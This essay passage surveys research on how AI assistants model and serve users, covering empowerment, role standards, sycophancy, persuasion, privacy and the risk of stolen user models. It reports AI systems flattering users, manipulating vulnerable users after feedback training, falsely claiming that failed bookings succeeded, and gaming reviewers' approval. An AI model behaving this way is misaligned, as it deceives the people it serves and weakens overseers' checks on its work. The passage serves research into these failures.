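where *s* is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions and S is the situation it leads to. I is the *mutual information* between them, meaning how much someone who learned the actions would find out about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If her actions have predictable results, E is simply the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. A person who can get to eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can get to sixteen has 4.

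Suppose a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for Ana, B and C lead to different rooms, and D leads to the same room as C. To maximise her empowerment, the robot opens B and C, without having to guess where she is going. But it needs to know how big she is, so even this method uses some facts about her.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with guessing a person's goal. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on a grid, and an AI could move them out of her way.

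| How the AI chose its moves | Trials in which the person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessing between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treating every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximising her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the AI had a short and correct list of possible goals, guessing the person's goal was faster. Otherwise guessing often failed, because the AI sometimes pushed a block onto the square she wanted to reach. She then stopped beside the block, so the AI got no further information about her goal. Du and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method with real people in a game about landing a spacecraft. The AI learned to steady the craft, and the players succeeded more often, though an assistant that knew the landing site did better.

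*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the idea to more complicated settings. Its method measures the influence of a person's actual actions rather than the most influence she could have. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant using this method scored 91 with a simulated cook, compared with 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's reward function. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the one that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, and the study didn't include real people.

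The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well the person does on average. One assumption is that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. An AI that knows nothing about her could reasonably assume this, but no real person's goals are spread that way.

### When more options are worse

People often want things that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but we wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Promises also work by removing options. If Ana wanted to sign an agreement that the house would stay in the family, an AI that maximised her empowerment would advise against it.

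While Ana is in the mountains, such an AI would probably let both offers expire, because she could still sell the house later but couldn't easily buy it back. That seems sensible. But suppose she comes home and decides to sell to the family. Either sale means giving up the house, and the developer's extra 30,000 would let her do more afterwards, so the developer's offer is better by this measure.

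Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different. Ana can sell the house or keep it, which gives her one bit of empowerment. If there are 40 boxes in the kitchen, she can also stack them in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders, which gives her about 159 bits. An AI that counted every arrangement would protect her freedom to rearrange the boxes ahead of her freedom to keep the house. The 2024 version partly avoids this by using her behaviour, since she is unlikely to restack the boxes often. But her behaviour is an imperfect guide to what matters to her, and it contains little evidence about a choice she will make only once.

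Empowerment is most useful when the AI knows little about a person's goals and can remove an obstacle without closing off other options. It works less well once the person has made a decision. The AI then needs to know what they decided and help them carry it out, even if that leaves them with fewer options.

### Doing the job properly

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with the standards of its role instead of the preferences of its user. If the AI does one narrow job, the standards are those of that job. If it is a general assistant, people should ask what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this when they have people rate a chatbot's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, because the raters are judging how well a reply meets a standard rather than reporting what they personally want.

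Suppose Ana hires a lawyer to handle her mother's estate. Before meeting her, he knows he should keep her affairs confidential, follow her lawful instructions, explain the risks and refuse to represent a buyer as well. A good nurse knows to check for allergies before giving a drug and to ask about pain. An AI could learn standards like these from general training, with no data about Ana. They would protect her from many of the mistakes an AI with a poor model of her might make.

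Roles also help when a person's preferences change merely because of time or mood. An AI that maximises Ana's preferences has to decide whether to follow the ones she had in March or the ones she has in June, but a good assistant doesn't have to choose. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it lets her values change through reflection or experience, and it doesn't manipulate her. When a choice is hard and neither option may be better, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. Unlike an AI that aims only to satisfy her, it would refuse to help her hurt someone in a moment of anger.

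A role still requires knowledge of the particular person, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assistants would have to learn each user's preferences. The role determines how to use that knowledge, and often which facts to look for. A nurse giving Ana an injection needs to know her allergies and little else. A nurse caring for her in her last months needs to know whether she wants to hear bad news straight away, who should be in the room and how much pain she would accept to stay awake. Broader roles require more knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general assistant to understand the values behind a person's requests, which may matter more than the requests themselves. Such an assistant would still face much of the difficulty of working out what someone values.

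Role standards can also conflict when the AI lacks knowledge of the person. Ana told her AI to sell the house for whatever it could get. One professional standard is to follow a client's instructions, and another is to get her a good price. Both favour selling to the developer. A third is to avoid irreversible steps when the client may not have foreseen the consequences, and that favours waiting. The standards alone don't settle which should take priority on Friday, because that depends on what Ana had in mind. But a conscientious lawyer would have asked her, before she left for the mountains, what to do if a buyer wanted to knock the house down.

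## What can go wrong when an AI models a person closely?

Deference, empowerment and role standards all need only modest knowledge of Ana. This is an advantage because detailed knowledge is hard to get and may be dangerous for an AI to have. A lawyer who knew Ana as well as she knows herself could serve her very well, but he could also flatter her, talk her into a bad sale or pass on what he knew to a buyer. What he did would depend largely on who paid him and for what. Similarly, some of an AI's harms come from how much it knows about a person, and others from what its developers reward. Giving the AI less information may prevent the first kind, but the second kind requires different training.

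### The case against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives several reasons for caution about advanced AI that learns how people judge, choose and think. The main one is that people lose an independent check on its work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and its plans for some invented test cities look good. If it knows about trains and nothing about people, the plans probably are good. If it also has a model of what its reviewers approve of, the plans may look good only because the AI has found what convinces them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of how well he knows the subject.

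Some invented figures show how much a check can lose. Suppose Ana approves 90% of good plans for her mother's house and 10% of bad ones. One AI chooses plans using what it knows about roofs and contracts, and 80% of its plans are good. Once Ana has approved a plan, the chance that it is good rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%.

Suppose an AI perfectly predicts which plans Ana would approve and picks one of them at random. If only 10% of possible plans are good, and Ana would approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, then half of the plans she would approve are bad (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). Ana will approve whatever this AI proposes, so she can't use her approval to judge whether a plan is good, and she has a 50% chance of getting a bad one.

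An emulation of Ana would be harder for her to check, even if it never tried to please her. It would be bad at arithmetic in the same ways she is, so she would tend to overlook its mistakes.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a bug reverses the goal of an AI that models only prices, the AI sells Ana's house for as little as possible. If the AI also models her brother and her promise to her mother, it looks for the sale that would hurt her most. A commenter on their post pointed out that OpenAI had already had a bug like this, which reversed the sign of the reward while GPT-2, an early language model, was being trained on people's ratings. The raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

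Even without such a bug, a system that predicts people well is close to one that manipulates them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. They also say that a model of goal-seeking people might contain parts that seek their own goals, though they think this adds only a little risk.

### Could developers avoid it?

One commenter replied that an AI without such models would be much less useful. Picking out what people want from everything an AI might do takes many bits of information, and a general rule such as "avoid large changes" supplies only a few. An AI that has enough information to be very useful, and interprets it correctly, already understands people well. The commenter thought that developers could realistically leave such models out only if the whole world coordinated or one developer was far ahead.

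Kumar and Garrabrant had anticipated much of this. They admitted that it was unclear how to make good use of an AI that knew nothing about people, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. They didn't consider their arguments decisive, but they wanted more research on the approach because so few people were working on it.

They also noted that an AI trained on human writing and video would be more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers have since built the leading assistants from human writing, so an assistant like Ana's can't realistically do without general knowledge of people. But it will have a detailed model of Ana herself only if somebody lets it read her emails or keep a memory of their conversations. Several experiments have tested what this personal information adds to the risk.

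### Flattery

Suppose Ana snaps at her brother on the phone and asks her AI whether she was wrong. If it knows she is grieving, it could use that to tell her the truth kindly or to excuse her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts as though each student were asking. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how often replies did not suggest that the person asking was in any way at fault, and how this changed, in percentage points, when the model also had the student's chat history or a short memory profile based on it.

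| Model | No fault suggested, without personal information | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Knowing the student better doesn't seem to explain the increases. Students rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and higher ratings did not go with more agreement. The chat histories contained more detail than the profiles but had a smaller effect in three models. Each profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the facts. Three models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student.

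Detail did matter when the students asked about politics. The two models tested described government policies in terms closer to a student's views only when they had worked out those views. A very accurate understanding moved their descriptions a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim didn't deserve it. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to get a model to agree. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the fit between the profile and the person mattered here.

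The researchers also varied the qualities they trained a model to show. Another AI wrote marking schemes for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without being told to encourage flattery. The scheme for social harmony still rewarded replies that avoided correcting users' factual errors. A small model trained with these schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% when the schemes favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results.

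The differences between the 14 models are larger than either effect. With no profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding the profile raised the rate by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. So an assistant can know something about Ana without flattering her, and how its developers built it probably matters more than whether it has her profile.

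### Persuasion

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement with it than a human opponent without them. That comparison mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of facing GPT-4. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but the *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this finding because of a calculation error.

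A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect on persuasion. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. To personalise the conversation, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained it on nine further facts about people.

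In a third experiment, personal information backfired. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people about a fictional city's flood-barrier budget, on which nobody could already have an opinion. An assistant argued against the experts' advice, using the same arguments for everyone, but for some participants it explained those arguments through analogies with their work, studies or hobbies.

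| Experiment | Effect of personalising on persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Odds of greater agreement 48.7% higher | 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 0.43 points more, on a 100-point scale | 0.22 to 0.64 more |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | 7.1 points less, on a 100-point scale | about 0.5 to 13.5 less |

When Yazan and colleagues' assistant was also warm, the loss disappeared. But neither its tone nor its analogies detectably changed what people decided. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

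The model's accuracy may matter too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while appeals that fitted the recipient raised more in only one.

These results are a poor guide to what a very detailed model could do, because none of the experiments used anything like a two-hour interview with the target, let alone an emulation. Demographic facts hardly improve predictions of what a person will say, so it isn't surprising that they hardly help to persuade her. Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier failed to find any benefit from personalising, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they similarly warned that this result might be a lower bound.

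Changing the AI's aim had clearer effects. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the AI choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the effect of personalising, but the gain for leading commercial models was about 0.6 points. Telling the AI to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Where these methods made the AI more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

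A commercial motive can matter in the same way. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored products 27% of the time when a chatbot merely listed them first and 56% of the time when it actively promoted them, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and people knew that the chatbot would promote some of them. People who saw the promotions valued what they had chosen at least as much as people whom the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade. Ana therefore couldn't rely on her own satisfaction to detect that her assistant was working for the developer.

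### Singling out the vulnerable

An AI can also learn to exploit particular people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few who were gullible or dependent rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

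In a simplified example with 100 such users, giving everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns two. To earn all 100, the model has to tell the two groups apart. The reward therefore favors exploiting the two users, but the model can do this only if it has information that identifies them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

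The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before that training. Mixing in safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it backfired in a ticket-booking task. The model learned to talk users out of booking, instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded as it did without the filter.

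The experiment involved no real people, and its models were small by current standards. It shows that targeting can emerge from a plausible way of training an assistant, but not how often. The result is still worrying for Ana, who might belong to the 2% in the month after her mother's funeral but not a year later. A detailed, up-to-date model of her would include that change. Wyeth's plan avoids this particular incentive to target her, because imitation learning rewards a program for predicting Ana rather than pleasing her.

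### Who holds the model?

Even if Ana's AI served her perfectly, she could be harmed if someone else got hold of what it knows. Suppose the family would pay up to 450,000 for the house and Ana would accept as little as 380,000 from them. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at 415,000. If the family has a copy of Ana's preferences, they can offer 380,000 and wait, which costs her 35,000. They could also find her limit without stealing the whole model. If they knew it was between 350,000 and 450,000 and could secretly test offers on the model, ten yes-or-no answers would locate her limit to within 100.

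A predictor or an emulation would allow worse. Someone could rehearse sales pitches on it until one worked. If each pitch had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of persuading Ana, then in 5,000 attempts the chance of finding at least one that worked would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The real Ana would hang up long before that, but a copy on somebody else's computer couldn't, and the computer's owner could restart it after every attempt. If the copy was accurate, a pitch that worked on it would probably work on her. A stolen emulation would also remember her passwords and what her mother had told her in confidence.

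Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that an outsider who learns what Ana values can threaten those things to control an AI that cares about them. They list this among the risks from bugs, by which they mean poor security, but a commenter replied that anyone with goals is vulnerable to threats, even without a bug. A more detailed model of Ana would at least help a blackmailer choose a threat.

People may give an AI the material for a detailed model of themselves without noticing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Participants disclosed more each day, and the number of disclosures rose about 60% faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Yet participants whose chatbot had a memory didn't report sharing more than those whose chatbot had none. Other results were reassuring,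 since personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

An AI can also infer what people haven't disclosed. In Jain and colleagues' study, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at their political views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, though they had mostly used the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as writing and coursework. They could delete messages to keep them out of the study, but only six of the 38 did. Deleting a few sensitive messages might not help much if the rest support the same guess.

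Whoever runs the assistant can also change what it uses the model for. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that the aims behind a personalised chatbot are harder for its user to inspect than the order of a page of search results. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots show the user her memory profile and which details influenced each reply, and let her decide how much to personalise. These measures would help Ana notice if her assistant had recorded a wish to sell that she never expressed. They wouldn't protect her if someone else had a copy of the model, and she can't replace her values as she would a stolen password. She would be safer if the detailed model stayed on a device she controlled and her assistant received only what a task required, such as the lowest price she would accept from a family who meant to live in the house.
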